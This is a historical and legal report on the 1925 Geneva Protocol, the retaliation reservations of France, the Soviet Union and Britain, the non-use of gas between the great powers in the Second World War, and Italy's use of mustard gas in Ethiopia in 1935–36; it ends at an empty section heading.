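# Retaliation Reservations to the 1925 Geneva Protocol and the Non-Use of Chemical Weapons in the Second World War

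## Poison gas and the law before 1925

The Geneva Protocol is a one-page treaty, signed on 17 June 1925, in which states give up the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war. According to Zanders, in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, 146 states belonged to it in April 2025. The treaty does not ban making or storing these weapons. Many states, including France, the Soviet Union and Britain, joined on condition that they could answer gas with gas, so in practice they promised only not to use it first.

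In the Second World War the major powers built up large stocks of gas but did not use them on one another in battle. Italy had used gas in Ethiopia a few years earlier, however, and Japan used it in China. Historians still disagree about why the stocks elsewhere went unused. The usual explanation is fear of retaliation, and the main alternative is a shared revulsion against gas. Other possible reasons include armies being unprepared or reluctant to use it.

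In this report, a chemical weapon is a toxic chemical used in war to kill, injure or incapacitate. The term used at the time was "gas", which is imprecise because several of the agents are liquids.

### What gas did to people

Chlorine damages the lungs and chokes anyone who breathes enough of it. Phosgene also attacks the lungs, but its effects can take up to 48 hours to appear, with few earlier symptoms to alert a medic (History Learning, *Poison Gas and World War One*). Mustard gas burns the skin, eyes and any other tissue it touches, but the blisters appear only hours later. It also lingers, so it could injure soldiers on ground shelled days before. *Understanding chemical warfare in the First World War* (Jones, 2015) describes a British soldier, Sawyer Spence, who reached a Nottingham hospital twelve days after his exposure with one whole side of his back and legs blistered and septic.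 Both sides also used tear gases, which irritate the eyes and seldom kill. Nerve agents, which are far more lethal, came only in the 1930s.

France was the first to use gas in the First World War. Faith (2016), in *Gas Warfare*, dates the French army's tear-gas grenades to August 1914 and the first German irritant shells to October, and both failed. The best-remembered attack came on 22 April 1915 near Ypres in Belgium, when German troops released about 150 tonnes of chlorine and let the wind carry it over the Allied trenches. The Allied line broke, but the German command had seen the attack mainly as a diversion and had no reserves ready to push through the gap. Britain replied with chlorine at Loos in September, Germany introduced mustard gas in July 1917, and by 1918 gas was a routine part of artillery fire on every side. Maskell (2026), in *The legacy of chemical weapons, a century on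 from the ban*, gives an estimate of 124,000 tons of gas for the whole war.

Nobody knows how many casualties poison gas caused in the First World War. Faith counts 496,000 killed and wounded in the four countries with dependable data: France, Germany, Britain and the United States. The table in Spartacus Educational's *Poison Gases in the First World War* also covers the other belligerents and gives about 1.3 million casualties, including 91,198 deaths. Brunning (2023) gives similar totals in *Chemical Warfare*. Faith's figures nearly match the table's for Britain and the United States but are much lower for France (130,000 against 190,000) and Germany (107,000 against 200,000). Most of the remaining gap is Russia, which has 475,000 casualties and 56,000 deaths in the table. Historians dispute the Russian figures, which account for three fifths of all the recorded deaths, so the total of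 91,198 is less reliable than its precision suggests.

Gas's share of the war's dead was small on any count. The University of Kansas Medical Center's *Gas in the Great War* has it below 1 per cent, Maskell at up to 3 per cent. Since nine million or more soldiers died, 91,000 comes to about 1 per cent, and the higher estimate would need roughly three times as many gas deaths as even the longer table holds. Gas wounded far more men than it killed. British casualty clearing stations took in 160,970 gas cases between July 1917 and November 1918, of whom 1,859 died, and 77 per cent of the cases were mustard. (Faith attributes the majority of gas casualties in the war to phosgene, which is hard to square with the British figures, though those cover one army and the last sixteen months.)

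Gas was a disappointing way to win battles. The wind could stall a cloud or turn it back, and at Loos the British suffered 2,639 casualties and seven deaths from their own gas in three days. Shells depended less on the weather, but by then soldiers had masks. British troops got crude ones within weeks of Ypres and good ones by early 1917. A mask gave decent protection against lung agents if the wearer had it on in time, but it didn't protect his skin, which is a large part of why mustard did so much damage so late in the war. Hours in a mask also left men slow and exhausted, so armies kept firing more and more gas until the armistice. Whether that record counts as failure is still in dispute. Either way, an officer who remembered 1918 could have practical reasons for not using gas, whatever he thought of its morality.

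### The Hague Declaration and the ways round it

Gas was used in the First World War despite a treaty. At the Hague peace conference of 1899, states had agreed to abstain from using projectiles "the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". The full text, published by the International Committee of the Red Cross as *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, sets two conditions. The Declaration applied only in a war between its parties, and it lapsed as soon as a non-party joined the war on either side. The United States was never a party, so on a literal reading the Declaration ceased to bind anybody no later than April 1917, when the Americans entered the war.

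The words "projectiles" and "sole object" in the 1899 Hague Declaration on asphyxiating gases each left a gap. At Ypres, the Germans had let the wind carry the gas instead of firing it in projectiles. And if a shell scattered shrapnel as well as an irritant, its makers could claim that spreading gas was not its only purpose. Hansard (1915), the record of debates in the British Parliament, reports that on 18 May an MP named Denman asked whether any convention forbade gas that did not come out of a projectile. Harold Tennant, answering for the War Office, admitted that the terms covered only projectiles, but thought the aim was obviously to stop the use of gas, however it was spread.

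Four months later Britain released its own gas clouds at Loos. On Tennant's reading, this also broke the rule unless it counted as a reprisal, which is an otherwise unlawful act, limited in scale, meant to make an enemy stop breaking the law. If that was Britain's purpose, the attack failed to make Germany stop using gas.

The wording of other Hague rules was harder to evade. They banned poison and poisoned weapons outright, along with killing "treacherously" and using arms that cause unnecessary suffering. A 2020 article from NDU Press, the US National Defense University's publisher, maintains that hardly anyone disputed that the gases were poison, though people did argue over whether a drifting cloud killed treacherously. German lawyers could also make the much broader argument that an emergency in war could set international law aside altogether. The legal historian Miloš Vec traces this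 argument to the older doctrine of military necessity in *Challenging the Laws of War by Technology, Blazing Nationalism and Militarism* (2017). If the argument held, tighter drafting in 1899 would not have helped. Vec also found that German scholars of international law met the attack at Ypres with silence.

Scholars disagree about whether the Declaration survived the war. *The Geneva Protocol at 90* (2015), a history on Zanders's website The Trench, describes it as already defunct by 1925, whereas Vec treats it as still valid treaty law for its parties.

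### Banning use and banning possession

The Hague Declaration was a use ban, which forbids using a weapon but not developing, making or keeping it. A possession ban forbids all of these. The first modern possession ban on gas applied to the losers of the First World War but not to the victors. Article 171 of the Versailles Treaty of 1919, printed in the U.S. State Department's *Armament, munitions and material*, treats the use of gas as already prohibited and on that ground forbids its manufacture and import in Germany, along with materials specially intended for making, storing or using it. Article 172 gave Germany three months to disclose how it had made its wartime agents. Germany's allies had to accept similar terms in their own treaties, according to The Trench.

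Britain raised the question of a general ban on gas at the League of Nations in 1920. The League's commission of military officers thought that limiting production in peacetime would not restrict use in war, and that a ban on laboratory research was out of the question. The French delegate, René Viviani, argued that nobody could prevent the use of gas without preventing its manufacture, which would be harder than preventing the manufacture of guns. Many of the substances had ordinary commercial uses, he said, so a country with a big chemical industry had most of what it needed to make gas, whether it wanted gas or not.

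Viviani's point counts against a use ban as much as a possession ban. If governments cannot stop one another from making gas, a promise not to use it rests on good faith or on fear. Breaches of a use ban are usually easier to detect, because gassed soldiers are harder to hide than a stock of shells beside a dye works. The drawback is that each government has to assume the other side may have gas ready, and so has a reason to keep some. According to Zanders's history, the share of independent states with an offensive chemical programme was never higher than on the eve of the Second World War.

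The same argument came up at the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, where the United States, the British Empire, France, Italy and Japan met to limit armaments. A sub-committee on gas concluded that governments could restrict neither research nor manufacture. It thought the only workable limit was to ban the use of gas against cities and other large bodies of non-combatants, which would still have allowed its use against soldiers. The American delegation rejected this. Its advisory committee wanted gas classed with the poisoning of wells, and Elihu Root, a former secretary of state, drafted a resolution to that effect.

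Root's draft became Article V of the treaty on submarines and gas that the five powers signed on 6 February 1922. In the text (U.S. State Department, *Unperfected Treaty No. R–6*, 1922), they declared that the civilised world had justly condemned gas and agreed to be bound "as between themselves" not to use it. The article did not cover manufacture or storage. The United States ratified the treaty in June 1923, but it needed all five ratifications to take effect. France refused because it objected to the rules on submarines, so the treaty never came into force. The diplomats at Geneva reused most of Article V's wording in 1925. Five Central American states brought a similar ban into force among themselves in November 1924. Elsewhere the only general rules were those from The Hague, whose force after the war was uncertain.

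### Gas from the air

By the early 1920s, people feared gas attacks on cities more than gas in the trenches. Aircraft were gaining range and carrying heavier loads, and air-power theorists such as the Italian general Giulio Douhet and the American general Billy Mitchell argued for using gas in aerial warfare. Some of their readers imagined raids that would kill whole populations. Lord Robert Cecil, one of the founders of the League of Nations, cited this danger to keep gas on the League's agenda. He warned in 1921 that new inventions might allow the "wholesale destruction" of civilians by poison bombs, and said there was no reason to think such inventions would stop there.

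The League then set up a special committee, which put the question to chemists and bacteriologists and reported in 1924. According to Zanders's summary, the committee concluded that no one had solved the problem of protecting civilians, and that a hostile neighbour with a large chemical industry could research and produce gas in secret and strike without warning. One expert thought a mass gas raid was possible but unlikely to be purely chemical, given the newer explosives and incendiaries available. His view was closer to the air war that came after 1939 than the predictions of mass gas attacks were. The League never officially released the report, though it urged member governments to publicise the subject.

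Fear of gas complicates any explanation of its non-use in the Second World War. The fear made gas look monstrous, which strengthened the argument that no decent state would use it, but it also made the prospect of enemy retaliation seem unbearable. Even an exaggerated danger can deter a government if its leaders believe in it.

### How to tell fear from principle

Deterrence is restraint caused by fear of retaliation. A norm is a shared standard of what states should not do, which can restrain them even when they would gain from breaking it. Both can look the same because in either case nobody uses gas. The difference is visible when a state has gas, would gain from using it, and faces an enemy who cannot retaliate. If the state still refrains, that is evidence for the norm. If it uses gas there and holds back only where retaliation is likely, that supports deterrence.

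The record up to 1925 fits deterrence better than a norm against gas. In April 1915 Germany attacked enemies who had no lethal gas ready. Britain needed five months to reply and Russia more than a year. At least one German commander, Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria, worried beforehand that the prevailing winds would favour the Allies once they had gas, but the attack went ahead. After the war, according to The Trench, Britain used a chemical weapon against Bolshevik forces in 1919, Spain used several against Berber rebels in Morocco between 1921 and 1927, and France used mustard gas in the same colonial war. None of these targets could reply on anything like the same terms. There are also unproven claims of British gas bombing in Iraq and on the Indian frontier. A defender of the norm can fairly answer that it was still forming, or that European governments did not yet think it covered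 rebels and colonial subjects.

The trench war is hard to reconcile with deterrence, since from late 1915 both sides on the Western Front could expect retaliation and used gas anyway. Presumably fear of retaliation has to take effect before the first attack, because once both sides are using gas, they are already suffering retaliation.

The test can mislead in other ways too. A state may hold back because gas would do it no good, or because it has too little, and then its restraint is evidence for neither view. A victim with no gas may be covered by extended deterrence, an ally's threat to retaliate on its behalf. Worry about the opinion of neutral countries or one's own voters can also discourage use, but that worry comes from the norm and not from the enemy's stockpile. Non-use alone therefore settles little. Better evidence comes from what leaders and their staffs wrote at the time about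 why they were holding back and what they believed the other side had, though those beliefs were sometimes wrong.

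## The Geneva Protocol and the reservations of France, the Soviet Union and Britain

The Geneva Protocol came out of a conference of 44 states that met in Geneva on 4 May 1925 to finish a treaty on arms exports. The draft treaty had no article on gas. The League of Nations wanted the United States to join the treaty. A 1919 arms-trade convention had failed largely because the United States would not ratify it, and League members had agreed to leave out of the new text anything the Americans might find hard to accept. This made an American amendment hard to dismiss.

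### From an export ban to a ban on use

On 7 May Theodore Burton, the congressman who led the American delegation, proposed that the parties ban the export of gases intended for war. Zanders, who reconstructed the negotiation from the League's records, reports that Burton raised the two main difficulties himself. The parties would have to distinguish war gases from industrial ones, and an export ban would cut off states that made no gas while producers kept theirs. General Kazimierz Sosnkowski of Poland immediately proposed adding bacteriological weapons. The Hungarian delegate wanted an exemption for means of protection against gas, which mattered to Hungary because its peace treaty barred it from having any gas of its own.

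The Legal Committee looked at the proposal first, because it had no other work yet. It had to decide whether international law already forbade gas, since the draft treaty allowed export licences only for weapons that states could lawfully use. The members could not agree. Poland's legal adviser, Titus Komarnicki, saw the gas article of the 1922 Washington treaty, which was still not in force, as both a moral condemnation and an attempt to make law. The Hungarian delegate answered that the Versailles Treaty already bound all its parties. On 20 May the committee sent back four options and recommended none.

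In the Military Committee almost everyone thought a trade ban was worth little without a ban on use. General Alberto de Marinis of Italy said that international law contained no rule against gas, and that a trade ban alone would favour the powers that produced it. Smaller states argued that a country with dye works could make as much gas as it liked, while a neighbour without them could no longer buy any and would have to go without or start making its own. New production would be contrary to the League's purpose. The committee also reported that it was "practically impossible" to distinguish chemicals meant for industry or medicine from those meant for war.

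Russia was another worry. The Soviet government had declined to attend, and de Marinis expected that it "would certainly make reserves concerning the use of toxic gases". Britain and Italy wanted to leave the whole subject to a special conference, which the Russians might agree to join. Hugh Gibson of the American delegation then offered a draft that banned the use of gas and kept the ban on trading in it, but the committee still favored a later conference.

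The conference changed course on 5 June, when the Swiss delegate complained that it was about to do no more than express a hope. Burton replied that the more than forty states present could adopt Article V of the Washington treaty without another conference. If they would not, he said, President Coolidge was ready to call a conference of his own. Norway thought the League should abolish war rather than regulate it, but did not block the proposal. On 8 June Sosnkowski noticed that the drafters had left out bacteriological warfare and made a long speech asking for it to be restored. Burton had no instructions on the subject but agreed immediately. The delegates approved the text on 10 June, without the trade ban that had started the discussion, and signed it on 17 June.

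The right to retaliate was part of the debate before any government attached a reservation. According to Zanders, the smaller states objected because they feared losing the means to reply to a gas attack. A government that wants to be able to buy gas for that purpose already assumes that a reply would be legitimate.

### "As between themselves"

In the Protocol's preamble, the signatories repeat the 1922 condemnation of gas and state that they want the prohibition "universally accepted as a part of International Law". In the single operative sentence that follows, they accept the prohibition, extend it to bacteriological methods, and promise to be bound by it "as between themselves".

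The preamble refers to all nations, but the parties bind themselves only to one another. Under a closing clause, too, each state is bound only to the others that have deposited their ratifications. The wording comes from Root's 1922 draft, where it made sense because five naval powers were making an agreement and intended to invite other states later. The Geneva delegates used it in a treaty meant for the whole world.

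A state that had signed but not ratified the Protocol was not bound by it and could not claim its protection. Zanders adds that the Protocol did not protect insurgents or peoples without recognised statehood, such as those in colonies. Unlike the Hague Declaration, the Protocol remained binding between its parties when a non-party entered the war, so the entry of the United States in 1941 did not by itself release Britain and Germany from their obligations to each other.

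The Protocol has no provisions on inspection, punishment or what a state may do after a gas attack. Zanders addresses the last point by reading the Protocol as a contract. He argues that if one party breaks it, the agreement no longer applies and other parties to the conflict may respond with gas. On this view, the reservations only emphasised what the words "as between themselves" already meant.

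A contract among forty states does not obviously end for all of them when one breaks it. The Protocol's wording can just as easily describe a set of separate promises, of which a breach affects only some. The text also does not say whether a wronged party may retaliate without limit or only enough to stop the violation. France, the Soviet Union and Britain answered these questions for themselves in their reservations.

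### The three reservations

The French, Soviet and British reservations each have two clauses. Under the first, the ban binds the reserving state only toward other parties to the Protocol. Under the second, the ban no longer binds it toward any enemy that uses gas or whose allies do.

The sources differ by a few days on when the reservations took effect. *CBW and the Law of War* (1973), by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), dates the French ratification to 10 May 1926 and the Soviet accession to 15 April 1928. Hansard (1955), which printed the British government's own list, has 9 May 1926 and 5 April 1928. Both give 9 April 1930 for Britain. The difference is probably that SIPRI gives the dates on which France, as the treaty's depositary, notified the other states, while the British list gives the dates of deposit. Under the Protocol, a signatory's ratification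 took effect on deposit, but the accession of a state that had not signed took effect on the French notification. On that basis the better dates are 9 May 1926 for France and 15 April 1928 for the Soviet Union.

The wording differs in small ways that could have mattered. In SIPRI's English version, France owed the ban to states that had "signed or ratified" the Protocol, which read literally would include Japan and the United States, both signatories that had not ratified. The closing clause of the Protocol makes that reading hard to sustain, and the British text has "both signed and ratified". The French release clause operates "ipso facto", with no need for a declaration. The Soviet one covers an enemy's allies "de jure or in fact", so that a state fighting alongside the enemy without a formal treaty would count. This suits a government that had faced several intervening armies during the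 civil war, though Canada and Romania used the same phrase, so it may be no more than careful drafting. (The American lawyer George Bunn thought the expression ambiguous, according to SIPRI.)

Other governments also made reservations. SIPRI's list of parties as of September 1939 has 43 entries, 20 of them with reservations. The 43 include Austria and Czechoslovakia, which Germany had by then absorbed. The Netherlands attached a release clause for gas but not for bacteriological weapons, so its promise not to use the latter was unconditional. De Marinis had been right about the Russians, but his own country, Italy, joined without reservations, as did Germany and Poland. A right to retaliate in kind would have meant little on paper for Germany, because the Versailles Treaty barred it from making gas.

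The three governments' motives must be inferred from their positions. At the 1925 conference, as at most others, France said it wanted collective security and an assurance that the civilised nations would unite against any aggressor. It had a long border with Germany but had received no such assurance. It was also the first state on SIPRI's list to ratify, so its reservation set the terms on which it would deal with every state that ratified later. Because no international body was committed to punishing a gas attack, the ability to retaliate was the only sanction France could count on.

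The Soviet Union was outside the League and had taken no part in the drafting. Several of its possible enemies belonged to alliances, so the wide definition of an ally in its reservation is easy to understand. Britain probably waited until 1930 to ratify because it wanted the Soviet Union to join; in 1925 it had proposed a special conference that the Russians might attend. By the time Britain ratified, the Soviet Union, Germany, Italy and France had all joined. *Legal Aspects of the Geneva Protocol of 1925*, a 1970 article by the American international lawyers Baxter and Buergenthal, cites a 1930 ministerial statement to Parliament that the Protocol prohibited tear gas but not smoke screens.

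SIPRI also takes seriously a reason the states shared for including the ally clause. Treaties on the conduct of war are written for many states, but in a war between two coalitions they work more like an agreement between two sides. If one member of a coalition starts using gas, the position of every opponent changes, including those it has not yet attacked. Allies also differ in how much gas they have and how exposed their cities are. The ally clause dealt with this by treating each coalition as a unit.

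### What the reservations changed

The party clause changed nothing. It repeats what "as between themselves" and the closing clause already provide, and SIPRI calls it superfluous.

The release clause is a different matter, because without it Britain's most secure legal ground for answering a gas attack with gas would have been reprisal, which has limits. According to SIPRI, the ban remains in force during a reprisal, and Britain would be breaking it by way of exception. Its reply could be harsher than the original attack but would have to stay in reasonable proportion to it and stop once the enemy gave up gas. The enemy would have no right to take reprisals against a lawful reprisal. Under these conditions, a week of mustard shelling against one British division would not justify using gas along the whole front until the war ended.

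Under the release clause, Britain's obligation would lapse once an enemy used gas, so British retaliation with gas would not break the law or require an exception to it. SIPRI reads the suspension as lasting for the rest of the hostilities. No rule of proportion applies, and the enemy cannot revive the obligation by stopping. Britain would also decide for itself whether the enemy had used gas, since neither the Protocol nor the reservation provides for an inquiry.

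Reciprocity, the principle that a state owes an obligation only to those who keep it, sits somewhere between the two. Frits Kalshoven, a Dutch lawyer who had just finished a book on reprisals, wrote to Baxter at Harvard in January 1971 that they agreed on this point. Kalshoven (1971) saw reciprocity as a feature of the Protocol's obligations "in view of the reservations" and held that it operates differently from reprisals. SIPRI does not accept that the release clause is a simple case of reciprocity, because it thinks humanity and proportion limit reciprocity. It also thinks that parties without reservations could rely on reciprocity within those limits without saying so in advance.

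These lawyers' views differ less than they first appear to, except where two states had both joined without reservations. If Zanders is right, the victim of a violation could reply freely, because the contract would be over. On SIPRI's view, it could reply in kind, but within limits. If reciprocity comes from the reservations, as Kalshoven's letter suggests, a state without one could presumably respond only with reprisals.

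The closest thing to a general rule is Article 60 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. It lets a state specially affected by a serious breach suspend the treaty towards the offender. Any other party may also suspend it if the breach "radically changes the position" of every party. But paragraph 5 exempts provisions that protect the human person in treaties of a humanitarian character. The Convention does not apply to earlier treaties, though Baxter and Buergenthal, who cite all these provisions, called it "a highly authoritative guide to the interpretation of all treaties".

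How Article 60 applies to gas depends on what kind of rule the Protocol is. If it is a bargain about weapons, like a disarmament treaty, a gas attack lets the other parties suspend it, and the release clause adds rather little. If it is a humanitarian rule, meant to spare soldiers and civilians a particular kind of suffering, a breach does not suspend it and the victim is left with reprisals. SIPRI notes that in 1971 the Institut de Droit International, a learned society of lawyers, listed bans on particular weapons among the humanitarian rules. On that classification the reservations changed a great deal, because nothing else would have allowed the obligation to lapse. The preamble's language of conscience and civilisation favours the humanitarian reading, while the phrase "as between themselves" favours reading the Protocol as a bargain.

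SIPRI argues that the release clause should not be read literally, because a reservation must be compatible with the object of the treaty, and an unlimited right to use gas would defeat that object. On this reading, the clause can hardly allow much more than proportionate reprisals in kind. SIPRI adds that by 1973 a ban on gas had formed in customary law, which binds states regardless of their treaties, and that the reservations were therefore largely obsolete. Neither argument applies easily to 1939. The compatibility test became established only after the Second World War. The lawyers at Geneva in 1925 had been unable to agree that any general rule against gas existed, and fourteen years was a short time for a customary one to form. The Hague ban on poison might still have bound a state released from the Protocol, if gas counted as poison.

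The release clause also went beyond an ordinary right of reply in how it treated allies. It could apply even if the reserving state had not itself been attacked with gas, and on SIPRI's reading the victim did not even have to be its ally. The clause also allowed a reply against every member of the enemy coalition, including those that had not used gas. SIPRI finds this part hardest to defend, since in general only the state that breaks a rule is answerable for it. The clause put extended deterrence into legal form, because a state that used gas against a weak country could expect a lawful reply from a strong one.

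A minor violation could also release a state from the Protocol. If the Protocol covered tear gas, as the British government said in 1930, an enemy that used tear gas would have freed Britain to use mustard gas. Governments that disagreed about whether the Protocol covered tear gas could escalate to lethal agents, each convinced that the other had broken the law first. SIPRI describes how reprisals could escalate in this way and says that the ally clauses would make the escalation worse.

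Between a reserving state and its enemies, the Protocol worked as a no-first-use pact, under which each side gave up using a weapon first but could use it in reply. At the League's disarmament talks, many states opposed even retaliatory use, and some of those that insisted on a right to retaliate wanted retaliation to be collective and to follow an impartial investigation. A draft convention from those talks made the ban on gas depend on reciprocity and the ban on bacteriological weapons unconditional, but it never came into force.

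It is doubtful that the reservations changed what any government would have done. Britain had retaliated with gas in 1915, when its legal position was no better, and it is hard to imagine a government under gas attack holding back because it lacked a reservation. The reservations probably had more effect on expectations. Three major powers had publicly declared, years in advance, that they would consider retaliation lawful, which gave them a reason to keep the weapons needed for it.

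### Who owed what in September 1939

When Germany invaded Poland on 1 September 1939, all the European great powers were parties to the Protocol. The dates of joining in the table come from SIPRI, except the French date, which is corrected above, and the American date, because the United States ratified after SIPRI's volume appeared.

| State | Joined | Conditions | Position in September 1939 |
|---|---|---|---|
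| Germany | April 1929 | None | Owed the ban to Poland, Britain and France |
| Poland | February 1929 | None | Owed the ban to Germany and the Soviet Union |
| France | May 1926 | Party clause, release clause | Owed the ban to Germany until Germany or an ally of Germany used gas |
| Britain | April 1930 | Party clause, release clause | As France |
| Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Africa, India | April and May 1930 | Party clause, release clause | As Britain, each in its own right |
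| Soviet Union | April 1928 | Party clause, release clause covering allies "de jure or in fact" | Owed the ban to Poland and, though not at war with them, to Germany and the other parties |
| Italy | April 1928 | None | Neutral; owed the ban to all parties |
| China | August 1929 | None | Owed the ban to all parties, but not to Japan |
| Japan | Signed; ratified in 1970 | – | Neither owed nor could claim anything under the Protocol |
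| United States | Signed; ratified in 1975 | – | As Japan |

Germany's promise was unconditional, but reservations apply in both directions. Because Britain owed Germany the ban only on certain conditions, Germany owed it to Britain only on the same conditions. SIPRI bases this general rule on the principle of reciprocity, which the Vienna Convention later codified. A gas attack by Britain or any of its allies would therefore have released Germany from the ban towards Britain. This gave each coalition a reason to keep its weaker members under control, since one panicky general could end the legal protection of them all.

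Germany and Poland were the only opponents in the opening days who had both joined without conditions. Had Germany used gas on Polish troops, Poland's right to reply would have depended on the disputed rules about reprisal and reciprocity. Britain's right would not have depended on them, because Germany was a power "at enmity" with Britain from 3 September and its armed forces would have failed to respect the prohibition. The British text does not require an attack on British soldiers, a request from Warsaw or an attempt to make Germany stop first. It is less clear whether an attack on 1 or 2 September, before Britain was at war, would have counted. The same uncertainty applies to Italy, which had used gas in Ethiopia and entered the war against Britain in 1940. The phrase "fail to respect" is in the present tense and most naturally refers to conduct in the current war.

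### Japanese gas and Britain's promise to Germany

Japan used gas in China from 1937. It became Germany's ally under the Tripartite Pact of September 1940 and went to war with Britain in December 1941. The Protocol did not bar Britain from replying with gas against Japan, because Japan was not a party and Britain was bound only toward parties. It is less clear whether Japan's use of gas in China freed Britain to use gas against Germany.

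Because Britain was at war with Germany, and Germany's ally Japan was using gas in China, the wording of Britain's reservation released it from the Protocol towards Germany. The text does not require the victim to be British or allied to Britain, or Britain to be at war with Japan, so the release could be dated from the Tripartite Pact of 1940. A German lawyer might have replied that a pact intended mainly to deter the United States did not make Japan an ally in the European war, but that argument was much weaker after December 1941.

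Germany would have had a better defence in the phrase "the prohibitions laid down in the Protocol", because Japan had never accepted those prohibitions, and a state can hardly fail to respect a rule that does not bind it. The Allied prosecutors in Tokyo seem to have seen this difficulty, since they charged Japan over gas in China under the Hague Declaration, the Hague ban on poison and Article 171 of the Versailles Treaty, and not under the Protocol. The judgment contained no specific finding on the charge.

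SIPRI takes the other view, that the use of gas triggers the release clause whether or not the user is a party. It admits that this makes the reservations incoherent, since a government would be treating the ban as a private contract in the party clause while expecting outsiders to observe it in the release clause. SIPRI's reading is still more convincing, because a government would want an ally clause to cover attacks by allies outside the treaty. If only a party could trigger the clause, Britain would have had to refrain from using gas against Germany even while a German ally outside the treaty gassed British troops.

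A German lawyer could still have objected that one state does not answer for another's crimes, and that Germany had given Japan no help with gas in China. SIPRI would accept that as a limit on reprisals, since an ally must at least have actively supported the violation to share responsibility for it. The text of the British reservation contains no such limit.

The Soviet position was similar. Japan was already Germany's ally by treaty when Germany attacked in June 1941, so the Soviet Union, on a literal reading of its reservation, was free to use gas against Germany from the first day. Japan's use of gas did not release Germany in the same way, because Japan was Germany's own ally.

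If this reading is right, the Protocol did not oblige Britain and the Soviet Union to refrain from using gas on Germany for most of the war, so the treaty obligation alone cannot explain why they held back. The norm against gas may still have influenced them, since leaders can feel bound by a rule even when its detailed terms would release them, and most of them had probably never read those terms.

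## Italy's use of gas in Ethiopia, 1935–36

Italy invaded Ethiopia on 3 October 1935 and was using gas within three months, the first time one party to the Geneva Protocol had used it against another. Italy had ratified the Protocol on 3 April 1928 without a reservation. Ethiopia joined only as the invasion approached, also without one. The ICRC's *Protection contre la guerre chimique* (1935) records that the Ethiopian legation in Paris notified France of its accession on 18 September, and SIPRI dates the French notice to the other parties to 20 September. The Dutch Treaty Database gives 7 October, four days after the invasion. These differences in date do not affect Italy's obligations, because the first reliable reports of gas come from late December.

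According to *Proteste inascoltate* (Carnevale, 2023), a history of the Ethiopian protests drawn from diplomatic archives, Emperor Haile Selassie joined the Geneva Protocol so that he could appeal to the League of Nations if Italy broke it. Ethiopia had few other defences, with no gas and almost no air force. The 3,000 gas masks it ordered from Japan reached the port of Djibouti after the war was over. Many of its soldiers wore light clothing and went barefoot or in sandals, which left their skin exposed to mustard gas.

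### Mussolini's authorisations

Gas was part of the Italian plan from the beginning. Mussolini's directive of 30 December 1934, in which he decided to invade, called for absolute superiority in artillery and gas. In May 1935 the chiefs of staff confirmed that the air force would use gas to terrify the Ethiopians, and by August the army had set up chemical units in Eritrea and Somalia. Italy meanwhile complained falsely to France that foreign ships had delivered gas to Ethiopia, and Italian pressure helped stop French arms deliveries.

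General Rodolfo Graziani, the commander in the south, asked for permission to use gas on 8 September, before the war started. Mussolini gave it on 27 October and again in mid-December, and Graziani first used gas on 24 December. Marshal Pietro Badoglio, the commander in the north, used gas before he had permission. After an Ethiopian offensive surprised his army, his aircraft dropped mustard bombs along the Takkaze river on 22 and 23 December. Mussolini gave him permission on 28 December.

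Badoglio probably did not use gas out of desperation. Carnevale thinks Badoglio's front was never in danger of collapse. SIPRI, in *The Rise of CB Weapons* (1971), reached a similar view from the orders and battle plans in Badoglio's memoirs, and regarded the first gas attacks as experiments.

Mussolini interrupted the gas attacks once, in January 1936. At the turn of the year, Italian aircraft had bombed a Swedish field hospital, and a Franco-British compromise plan to end the war had just failed. On 1 January he told Badoglio to avoid incidents that would turn world opinion against Italy, though he added that he personally favoured a hard war. Days later he asked Badoglio to suspend gas attacks. Fulvio Suvich, the under-secretary for foreign affairs, had advised this because of the political repercussions. TheCollector's *The Second Italo-Ethiopian War* reports that Badoglio argued against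 stopping because he thought gas was the best way to break Ethiopian morale.

The pause in the north lasted two weeks at most, since the Ethiopian government's list of gas attacks includes one at Makale on 21 January. In the south, Graziani used 1,700 kg of gas in a battle between 12 and 15 January. In February Badoglio's aircraft dropped more than 100 tonnes of mustard gas on a single mountain, Amba Aradam, in five days. Mussolini also authorised bacteriological weapons, which the Protocol banned too, but Badoglio refused to use them because he could not predict the consequences.

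### How much gas, and how many casualties

The Italian air force stated in a secret 1953 report that its aircraft had dropped 1,020 large mustard bombs in the north, and 267 small mustard bombs and 271 phosgene bombs in the south. The large bombs alone held about 216 tonnes, based on the fill Carnevale gives for each. Later historians put the total for the war at 350 tonnes or more. A Soviet estimate that Italy brought in about 700 tons is compatible with this, because Carnevale says Italy shipped at least twice as many bombs as it dropped.

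A US Army bulletin of 1941, based on British information, lists 4,336 mustard bombs and 540 filled with an arsenic-based irritant, far more than the 1953 report does (Grip and Hart, *The use of chemical weapons in the 1935–36 Italo-Ethiopian War*, 2009). The bulletin may include many small bombs that the 1953 report left out, but the two counts remain unreconciled. The bulletin and Carnevale also mention gas shells for artillery, so SIPRI was wrong to conclude in 1971 that only aircraft had delivered gas.

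The sources also disagree about whether Italian aircraft sprayed gas. Haile Selassie told the League that early bombs had little effect and that the Italians then fitted sprayers to their aircraft, which covered soldiers, civilians, cattle and lakes with a "deadly rain". SIPRI accepted this and added that gas casualties rose enormously once spraying began. But Carnevale reports that Italy tested sprayers in January 1935 and abandoned them two months later in favour of a bomb that burst in the air. People underneath could easily have mistaken its contents for spray, though Italy may also have used sprayers.

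The Italians used mustard gas to protect the flanks of advancing columns, to make the towns at the centre of Ethiopian supply lines unusable, and to turn retreats into routs. SIPRI reports four successive days of attacks in early April on one of those towns, Korem, with many civilian casualties. John Melly, the doctor who led the British Red Cross unit, wrote that month that his staff had treated hundreds of gas victims, including infants in their mothers' arms. Mattioli (2003), in *Entgrenzte Kriegsgewalt*, quotes him as saying that this was neither a war nor even a massacre, but the torture of tens of thousands of defenceless people.

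Nobody knows how many people the gas killed or injured. Historians usually cite a Soviet figure of 15,000 gas casualties out of about 50,000 casualties in the Ethiopian army. This figure leaves out civilians, and the total of 50,000 is hard to reconcile with the Ethiopian government's 1946 claim that 275,000 soldiers and civilians were killed between October 1935 and May 1936. Haile Selassie spoke of tens of thousands killed by mustard gas. Mattioli points out that neither side kept reliable statistics and that Ethiopia had no civil registers, so even its population can only be estimated. The medical reports are better evidence. By March 1936 several ambulance units were each treating a hundred or more gas cases a day, and they worked on only part of the northern front.

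Gas probably shortened the war without changing its outcome. One estimate in SIPRI's volume is that gas saved Italy nine months, because the rains would otherwise have stopped the campaign before Addis Ababa fell. SIPRI itself thought Italy would eventually have reached the capital anyway unless other powers had intervened much more forcefully.

### The reprisal defence

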